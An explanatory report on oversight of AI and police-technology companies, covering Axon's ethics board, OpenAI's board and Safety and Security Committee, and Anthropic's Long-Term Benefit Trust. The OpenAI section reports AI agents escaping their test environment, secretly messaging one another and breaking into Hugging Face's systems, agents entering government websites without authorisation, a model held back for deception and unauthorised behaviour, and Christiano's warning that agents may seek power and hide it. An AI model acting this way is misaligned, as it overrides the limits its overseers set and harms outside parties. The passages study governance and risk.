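Axon has since released several products like those the old board discussed. One of them, Draft One, writes a first draft of a police report from an officer's body camera audio. In 2019 the board had urged Axon to build products with audit trails, so that outsiders could check how police used them. In Techdirt's *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025), Matthew Guariglia and Dave Maass reported on an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that examined records from police agencies using Draft One. They wrote that the product "seems deliberately designed to avoid audits". Axon replied that transparency and accountability were essential to its AI products. If the EFF is right, Axon ignored one of the old board's plainest recommendations, though it might have done so even if the board had stayed.

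In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced the Body 5 camera, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, and a set of features called Guardian. One feature scans live body camera video for signs of conflict and alerts a person, who watches and decides whether the officer needs help. In the announcement, Axon called its independent council a key part of responsible innovation but did not report what the members thought of either product.

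Axon has also expanded in drones. In November 2026 it agreed to a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*. Police send such drones ahead of officers to emergency calls, and Axon says some agencies have cut their response times by as much as 65%. Even without Tasers, the drones raise the old board's questions about surveillance.

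Face recognition offers the clearest comparison between the two bodies. On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of the technology on the body cameras of about 50 officers. The software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent or likely to escape, and another 724 wanted on serious warrants. Officers on the street did not learn of matches, which staff reviewed later at the station.

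In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) described the trial as early research, not a launch. He wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019, that a person would check every match, and that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its council. He did not say what those insights were or whether the council had supported the trial.

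In the trial, Axon had not clearly met the 2019 report's condition of equal performance. It acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle could still affect results more for people with darker skin. In the same story in the Sentinel Colorado, Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations. He called a pilot "a great idea" in itself, but said that this one lacked transparency and accountability and that neither the police nor a vendor should make such a decision alone.

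Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and said that the trial had begun without her approval, which the police disputed, according to Biometric Update. Four months later she was still reviewing the assessment, although the Edmonton Police Commission had no objections, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Axon at first declined to name the software's supplier. In April 2026, CBC News revealed that it was the Israeli company Corsight AI in *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026). The documents also described a system outage and a possible extension of the trial. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told CBC that this was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. Citizen Lab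 republished her remarks in *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

Factors other than the change of advisers may help explain why Axon resumed face recognition. The software had improved, other police forces were already using it, and Smith had only promised to wait. The old board might have accepted a trial, but it would probably have asked for the test results first, and it could have published its opinion once the trial was public.

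### Resigning or staying

The resignations probably helped to stop the school drones. Axon paused the project the day the nine members resigned, four days after announcing it, although it was also facing plenty of criticism from outside the board. The nine had also made their reasons clear, which Alessandro Acquisti did not do when he resigned alone from Google's council. But they did not persuade Axon to give up the idea of an armed drone, and they had no part in what it did next.

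The members who resigned knew they were giving up access. In their letter they wrote that the board had given them an "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were thinking of making. In 2019 members could send written questions to Axon's engineers and get detailed answers, but by 2025 Friedman was asking for the company's evaluations through the press. The former members could still publish, but Axon was no longer committed to discussing their work with them. In a January 2023 report on Taser drones, they recommended that any local use require lawmakers' approval and that a human always decide whether to fire.

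About three members stayed. Four had voted for the limited trial, so some of those who stayed may have thought the drone was worth testing and considered Smith's announcement a serious mistake but not a reason to leave. Whatever they thought of the drone, members also had a good argument for staying. Because Axon had made the school plan public, the confidentiality agreements no longer prevented the board from criticising it. Members could have finished their report, published it as the company's own advisers and kept their access to whatever Axon developed next.

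The argument for leaving was that access is worth little if the company stops consulting its advisers when it matters most. If the whole board had stayed, Axon could have kept citing it as evidence of careful development. Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, later told The Markup that commercial pressure can easily override ethics and that "law needs to be a backstop". On that view, the board would have lacked power whether its members stayed or resigned.

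If only three or four members had resigned, the rest could have held Axon to the operating principles and insisted on ratifying the replacements. But nine resigned, leaving hardly anyone to do so, and Axon could create a new body and define its role itself. A smaller protest might have preserved the board, but it would also have put less pressure on Smith to pause the drones.

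## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. The commercial business developed under the nonprofit's control, so the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, a power that the outside panels at Google and Axon never had. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. A board committee has since gained the power to halt the release of a model, and its membership has also changed several times.

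### Who has sat on the board

At the start of 2023 the nonprofit's board had nine members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; the investor Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

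| Date | Joined | Left | Circumstances | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | Hoffman, Zilis | Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his AI investments | 7 |
| July 2023 | | Hurd | Ran for the Republican presidential nomination | 6 |
| 17 November 2023 | | Altman, Brockman | The other directors removed them | 4 |
| Late November 2023 | Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers | Sutskever, Toner, McCauley | Part of the deal for Altman's return | 3 |
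| March 2024 | Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | | Expansion after the outside review | 7 |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | | Retired US Army general | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | | Machine learning professor | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | | Infrastructure investor | 10 |
| 2025 | | Simo | Became an OpenAI executive | 9 |
| November 2025 | | Summers | Stepped back from public commitments | 8 |
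| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | | Heads of the banks Nubank and BNY | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | | AI safety researcher | 11 |

Nobody replaced Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd in 2023, so the board shrank from nine members to six and a majority fell from five votes to four. When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's dismissal, it listed the four directors who remained: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who had joined in September 2021 (OpenAI (2021)). Before the vote, the board had three employees and three outsiders, so the outsiders needed an employee's vote to remove Altman, which Sutskever provided.

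Whether the vacancies decided the outcome depends on how the three former directors would have voted. Zilis might have been a fifth vote for dismissal. According to California Insider, she said in court in 2026 that she had become concerned about Altman's leadership while on the board, citing OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without first informing the directors. Hurd seems less likely to have supported the dismissal, since Altman later thanked him by name for his help during the crisis. On a board of nine, the four would have had to persuade at least one more colleague, and Altman would have been more likely to find out beforehand.

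### The dismissal and the return

The directors announced on Friday 17 November that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it hard for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and soon tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of that week. So neither person the board picked to run the company was willing to defend its decision.

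Late on Sunday, Microsoft, which had already promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, said it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. On Monday about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's offer made the threat believable because the staff now had somewhere to go together. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal (Fortune, 2023), and once he changed his mind, the board no longer had the majority that had acted on Friday.

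The directors kept their legal authority throughout, but they could not make anyone work for them. Without its researchers, the company would have been worth little to its investors and could have done little for its mission. Axon had carried on after nine of its advisers left, but OpenAI's directors gave way when employees threatened to leave.

Under the deal that brought Altman back, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. OpenAI named Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as the third director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman did not rejoin the board at first. The new directors promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman's message to staff thanked D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley for working with him on the solution, so the old board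 had at least some say in who succeeded it.

### What the outside review concluded

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately, and that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

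WilmerHale's lawyers criticised the directors for dismissing Altman quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to answer their concerns. The directors had not expected to destabilise the company. The lawyers concluded that the board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new directors declared their full confidence in him and Brockman, put Altman back on the board and elected three more members.

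OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor and Summers, who supervised the review, had joined the board through the same deal that restored Altman, so they had some reason to want that deal to stand. Still, the review confirmed that Altman's accusers had stated their reasons honestly, which a review designed only to vindicate him would be very unlikely to do.

The review does not prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with AI safety, though people often cite it as proof. McCauley testified in an Oakland court in 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Musk, one of its founders. She described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said there were growing doubts about whether the board meaningfully oversaw the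 commercial business. Directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety either, even when no particular product worries them.

Others at the trial supported parts of her account. Murati said that Altman had told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", although she had tried to bring him back in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Musk's complaint was that OpenAI had let its commercial arm overshadow its charitable mission, so the jurors did not have to decide whether the old board had been right to dismiss its chief executive.

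### A committee for safety decisions

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities and accused them of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. On 28 May the board created the Safety and Security Committee.

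The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory group, which OpenAI (2024) asked to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions and to report within 90 days. Four directors led it: Taylor as chairman, D'Angelo, Altman and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. McKay's *OpenAI Forms Safety and Security Committee* reports that several senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems. Altman was therefore reviewing the safety practices of a company he ran, alongside people who reported to him. The advantage was that the committee had detailed knowledge of OpenAI's systems from the first day, whereas the DeepMind Health reviewers had to pay consultants to acquire similar knowledge of the systems they reviewed.

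Paul Nakasone joined the board in June. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August. OpenAI described his work as research on AI safety and on making machine learning systems robust, and wanted him on the board as a director with technical expertise.

In September Altman and Taylor left the committee, and Kolter became its chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. The committee had previously advised the board, but it could now overrule Altman, the chief executive. Fortune (2024) reported that it could supervise the safety evaluation of new models and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

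The committee's members and formal mandate changed together, so it is hard to attribute later decisions to either change. If the committee became stricter after September 2024, Altman's absence or the new power to delay releases might explain it. Altman also kept his vote on the full board, which had created the committee and could have taken back its powers.

### What the attorneys general required

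In 2024 OpenAI proposed converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The first version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

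The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, with conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice, lists Delaware's conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more detailed. It uses "NFP" for the nonprofit, "PBC" for the new company and "SSC" for the Safety and Security Committee.

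Three main conditions govern membership of the committee and the two boards. The committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all of the company board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. Within a year, at least one other current nonprofit director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they cannot be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment".

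That last condition is weaker than it sounds, because the agreement lets the company's own board decide whether a director meets it. A board that wants to keep a colleague with business ties to OpenAI can find that the ties do not affect that person's judgement.

The Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model falls within OpenAI's own limits for acceptable risk. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. On those matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders".

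Most of this confirmed powers the committee already had under the board's September 2024 resolution, but outsiders could now hold OpenAI to them. The nonprofit must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. The ethics boards at Google and Axon relied only on promises that the companies could drop.

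The California agreement protects the committee's powers much better than its membership. It sets no number of members, length of term or grounds for removal. It names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring, and it would not stop the nonprofit's board from replacing him with another director who does not sit on the company's board. Delaware must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but it is unclear whether that includes a new chair.

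The rule about separate boards also covers only the chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were all directors of the company in 2026. If all three agreed, they could outvote Kolter.

### The appointments of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both boards. The company was considering a stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). Experienced bankers are an obvious choice for the board of a company considering a listing, but a less obvious one for judging whether an AI system is safe. Neither appointment helped meet the condition about a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

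Seven weeks later, on 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he joined both the Foundation's board and the company's, but the Foundation says he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and served as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. In 2024 he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards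 and Innovation, where he has worked on testing the most advanced models. He and Kolter are the only directors who have made their careers in AI research.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was joining because there was now a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these figures were his own beliefs and did not come from a model.

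Christiano argued that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, perhaps within several months, perhaps not for several years. Each improvement would then give the company more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements, and algorithms might advance more within six months than in the past decade. He also argued that AI agents, which developers train to earn as much reward as they can, may learn to pursue it by gaining power, undermining human control and hiding what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility. Fast progress would leave less time to fix the problem and make failure much more damaging.

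He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He wanted to give the committee expertise at a critical time. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the public to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

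One such appointment may not change much. A director who owes the organisation loyalty and confidentiality cannot criticise it as freely as an independent researcher can, so OpenAI's critics may have lost a credible voice. The new director also keeps his government post, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The recusal deals with the most direct conflict of interest, but it takes one of the government's most experienced people away from the work he knows best. TechCrunch thought it would do little to calm worries about the industry's influence on policy, in an article carried by Ammon News as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

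If the other four members have stayed, Christiano's arrival brings the committee to five, so it can no longer split two–two. He and Kolter would need to persuade only one of the other three to win a vote. When Kolter was the only member without a seat on the company's board, he had to persuade two others.

The appointment probably satisfies the condition about a second director as Delaware summarised it, since two members of the nonprofit's board, including the committee's chair, now have no seat on the company's board. California's wording is less clear, because "current NFP director" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025 or anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. Under the first reading, a new member such as Christiano does not count, and one of the older directors should have left the company's board by late October 2026. Under the second, Christiano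 counts. The second reading seems more natural given the condition's purpose, but the first would have separated the two boards further.

### What the committee is known to have done

In 2025 Kolter would not tell a reporter whether the committee had ever stopped a release. In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its questions or requests for data before a final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates who criticise OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony.

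This is the best public evidence that the committee has used its powers. It shows that the members do more than approve what management presents, and the informal delays suggest that they often affect the timetable without a formal decision. But Kolter did not identify the models, the problems or the length of the delays, which could have been anything from a week's wait for a missing test result to several months spent repairing a dangerous model. The company never resisted, perhaps because it respects the committee, or perhaps because the committee never asked it to give up much.

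On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was also more prone to deception than earlier ones, according to Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

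There is no public evidence that Christiano, who had joined the committee 19 days before, influenced the decision to hold the model back. As Beaumont reports it, Jain presented the decision as the company's, and neither she nor OpenAI's statement mentioned the committee. Management also had plenty of reasons to hold the model back, whoever sat on the committee. OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, and Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown.

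Accounts differ on who normally decides whether to release a model. TechCrunch wrote that the committee has the final say. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, an internal group of staff recommends safeguards and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Both accounts can be true if the chief executive normally decides and the committee can block a release. In that case, the committee's influence depends on what management tells it and when.

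A serious incident in the summer of 2026 raised that problem. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

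OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The company later gave the committee oversight of the investigation. TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the incidents and got no answer. The committee's formal mandate covers "model development and deployment", so it could have examined the tests. Its best-known power, over releases, would not have helped because the models had not reached release when they did the damage. To prevent such an incident, the members would have needed to hear about the warnings in June and understand their importance faster than OpenAI's own staff did.

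They may also lack the means to investigate for themselves. All of them are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to work on its charitable grants. OpenAI must give the nonprofit the personnel and resources it reasonably needs, but has not published the contract that sets out the details. OpenAI's committee has a veto, which the DeepMind Health reviewers lacked, but outsiders do not know whether it controls a budget as those reviewers did.

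### Do overlapping boards weaken oversight?

Critics of OpenAI's structure focus on the people who sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but before Christiano joined, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the company and would mostly have been using that power on themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

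Six of the ten directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Vélez, Vince and D'Angelo run companies that are OpenAI customers, and D'Angelo's chatbot platform, Poe, uses OpenAI's models. Taylor leads Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots on OpenAI's models. Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman owns about a third of Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that plans to supply OpenAI with electricity. SiliconANGLE valued his stake at around $1.6 billion.

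None of this proves that any director has put money before safety. The more plausible worry is the shared outlook that Kwak calls cultural capture. People who spend most of their meetings on growth, financing and a stock market listing may come to see a delayed product mainly as a commercial problem. Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support at the Musk trial when he described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have meant that the nonprofit does not employ safety researchers, but it was still a strange description of the body whose committee can halt a release. Nine of the eleven directors joined with or after Altman's return, so most of the board is "co-opted", researchers' term for directors who arrive after the chief executive has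 taken office.

One argument for the 2025 conditions is that they improve on OpenAI's first plan, which would have left the nonprofit giving away money with little control over the business. Aprill thinks the final agreement offers stronger protection, and even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, although it still described the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. The company's board, like the committee, may consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each. These directors also learn about commercial pressures early, whereas a wholly separate nonprofit board might hear of a risky product only when the company was ready to sell it.

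Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different things. The conditions clearly strengthened the committee's formal mandate, because its powers now rest on an agreement that a state can enforce. They did much less to change who uses those powers. The 2026 appointments had opposing effects and carried unequal voting power. The two bankers received votes on both boards, while Christiano can vote only on the nonprofit's board and its committee.

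Separating the boards completely would not remove the financial pressure either. When the restructuring closed, the nonprofit owned 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Not For Private Gain later valued the stake at close to $200 billion. The stake funds the nonprofit's grants to medical research and other causes. If the committee halted an important release and the company's value fell, the nonprofit would have less to give away. Kolter and Christiano may not weigh that loss when they decide whether a model is safe, but like every other director of the nonprofit, they are responsible for an endowment that depends on OpenAI's success.

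## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, from its founding to the 2026 stock listing

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the right to choose most of the company's directors but own no shares in it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up the trust in 2023 and kept it when the company listed its shares in November 2026. By then, nine people had served as trustees. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained, and one later trustee had left to become an Anthropic executive.

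### How the trust works

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and supervise the chief executive. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it argued that this arrangement pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. That causes few problems if a company's customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for themselves, but it works badly if the company does serious harm to people who never dealt with it, as a polluting factory does. Anthropic thought AI might do more harm of this kind than any earlier technology. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already allowed its directors to consider such harm, but only shareholders could hold them to account. It therefore created a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone. The shares have no value as an investment, but they allow the trust to elect and remove some of the directors.

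The trust has five seats. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits, and the company pays them only for "their time and service", as Anthropic put it in 2026. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and sitting trustees have elected new ones since then. Terms last one year. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the short terms make trustees face frequent reassessment by their colleagues. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but need not follow them. DeepMind kept more control over its health reviewers, because one of its executives made the final decision on new members.

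*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. The trustees choose directors, give advice, and receive advance notice of certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter. If the trustees thought a new model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors to stop the release or replace them with people who would, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release with a single vote.

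To do this well, the trustees need to know what is happening inside Anthropic. Morley and colleagues describe an agreement that lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or if the expense would be clearly unreasonable. The agreement is probably broad enough for the trustees to ask for outside experts, as the DeepMind Health reviewers did, but Anthropic would pay for them and could dispute the cost.

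Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which serves a stated aim, in this case the long-term benefit of humanity. Humanity cannot sue the trustees, but the company can, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critical reading of the company's charter, raises the concern that this gives investors a way to control the trust. An independent adviser later told the critic, somewhat reassuringly, that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. But Morley and colleagues name no public official who could defend the trust's powers, whereas California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its agreement.

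### How the trust filled its board seats

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was to elect its first director in 2023. Under the final design, the trust would start with one of five board seats and gain a second and a third as time passed or the company raised money. It was guaranteed a majority within four years. A reader's comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical article from 2024, quotes a timetable that gave the trust two seats from July 2024 and three from November. The board later grew to seven members, and the trust's share rose to four seats.

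| Trust's right to the seat | First appointee | Appointed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Jay Kreps, software executive | May 2024 |
| July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
| November 2024 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and White House official | February 2026 |
| When the board grew to seven | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 |

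Anthropic did not say who had appointed Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that the trust must have. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

The trust was slow to use its rights. It filled its second board seat about ten months after it could have done so, and its third about fifteen months after. Its appointees first outnumbered the other directors when Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three trust appointees and three other directors. By October 2026, the trust had held the right to a majority for almost two years, but its appointees had been a majority for less than seven weeks.

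### The empty seat and the casting vote

loops guesses that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in early October, and Anthropic's list of announcements from 26 October to 10 November included no new director.

Kreps's resignation means that the trust's appointees can lose a vote they would have won with a full board. Under the charter that loops analysed, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Suppose the trust's appointees all want to delay a model and the other three directors all want to release it. With a full board, the trust's four appointees win by four votes to three. With Kreps's seat empty, the vote is tied at three all, and Dario Amodei, who has already voted for release, decides the result.

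Directors seldom divide so neatly, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic's did in 2026. The trust's appointees may well agree with Amodei on most things. loops also expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing, so the casting vote may have changed. But the empty seat would matter when the overseers and the chief executive disagree, which is when oversight is most useful.

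Anthropic's description of the board is accurate even with the vacancy. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before it set the share price, the company wrote that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats. The vacant seat is the trust's to fill, and it can do so whenever it likes. The trust may have left the seat empty because it was short of people, as it was looking for new trustees at the same time.

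### Who the trustees have been

| Trustee | Served | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | From 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research institute |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | AI alignment researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center |
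| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Richard Fontaine | From June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, formerly at the State Department and National Security Council |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Former justice of California's Supreme Court, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
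| Ben Bernanke | From July 2026 | Economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | From October 2026 | Harvard astrophysicist and government science adviser |

The trust has not had five trustees since December 2023, when Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left the following April for his government post, and Shah, Bahl and Robinson were the only trustees for more than a year. They chose Kreps and Hastings. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, and Anthropic (2026) published warm farewells from both. No trustee is known to have resigned in protest, whereas most of Axon's ethics board did.

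The trust was down to three members again when Cuéllar left in August. Stubbs filled one of the two open seats in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other was still empty when Anthropic filed for its listing on 26 October, and none of the company's announcements over the next two weeks named a new trustee.

If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen a director when only three were serving. A small group can still choose well, but each trustee's judgement and each departure matter more.

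### From trustee to executive

When Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026, he planned to step down from the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for policy and government relations. Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the trust and that the remaining trustees would choose his successor through the usual process.

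The ban on equity is meant to let trustees choose directors without considering their own gain, but a senior job at the company can also be worth a great deal. Kwak lists the hope of such a job among the usual channels of capture. During Cuéllar's seven months, the trust elected Narasimhan, Bernanke and probably Liddell. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient towards the company in these decisions, but outsiders cannot rule it out because Anthropic did not say when it began talking to him about the job or whether he withdrew from the trust's business during the talks. A cooling-off period, during which a former overseer may not work for the organisation, would have delayed or prevented the move.

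Anthropic had good reasons to want him. He had co-led California's working group on the most advanced AI models and had served in three presidential administrations. He also gave up his seat on the trust, which is better than holding both positions. The lasting difficulty is that the remaining trustees now know a trustee can move straight into a top job at Anthropic, and any of them who might like one has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives.

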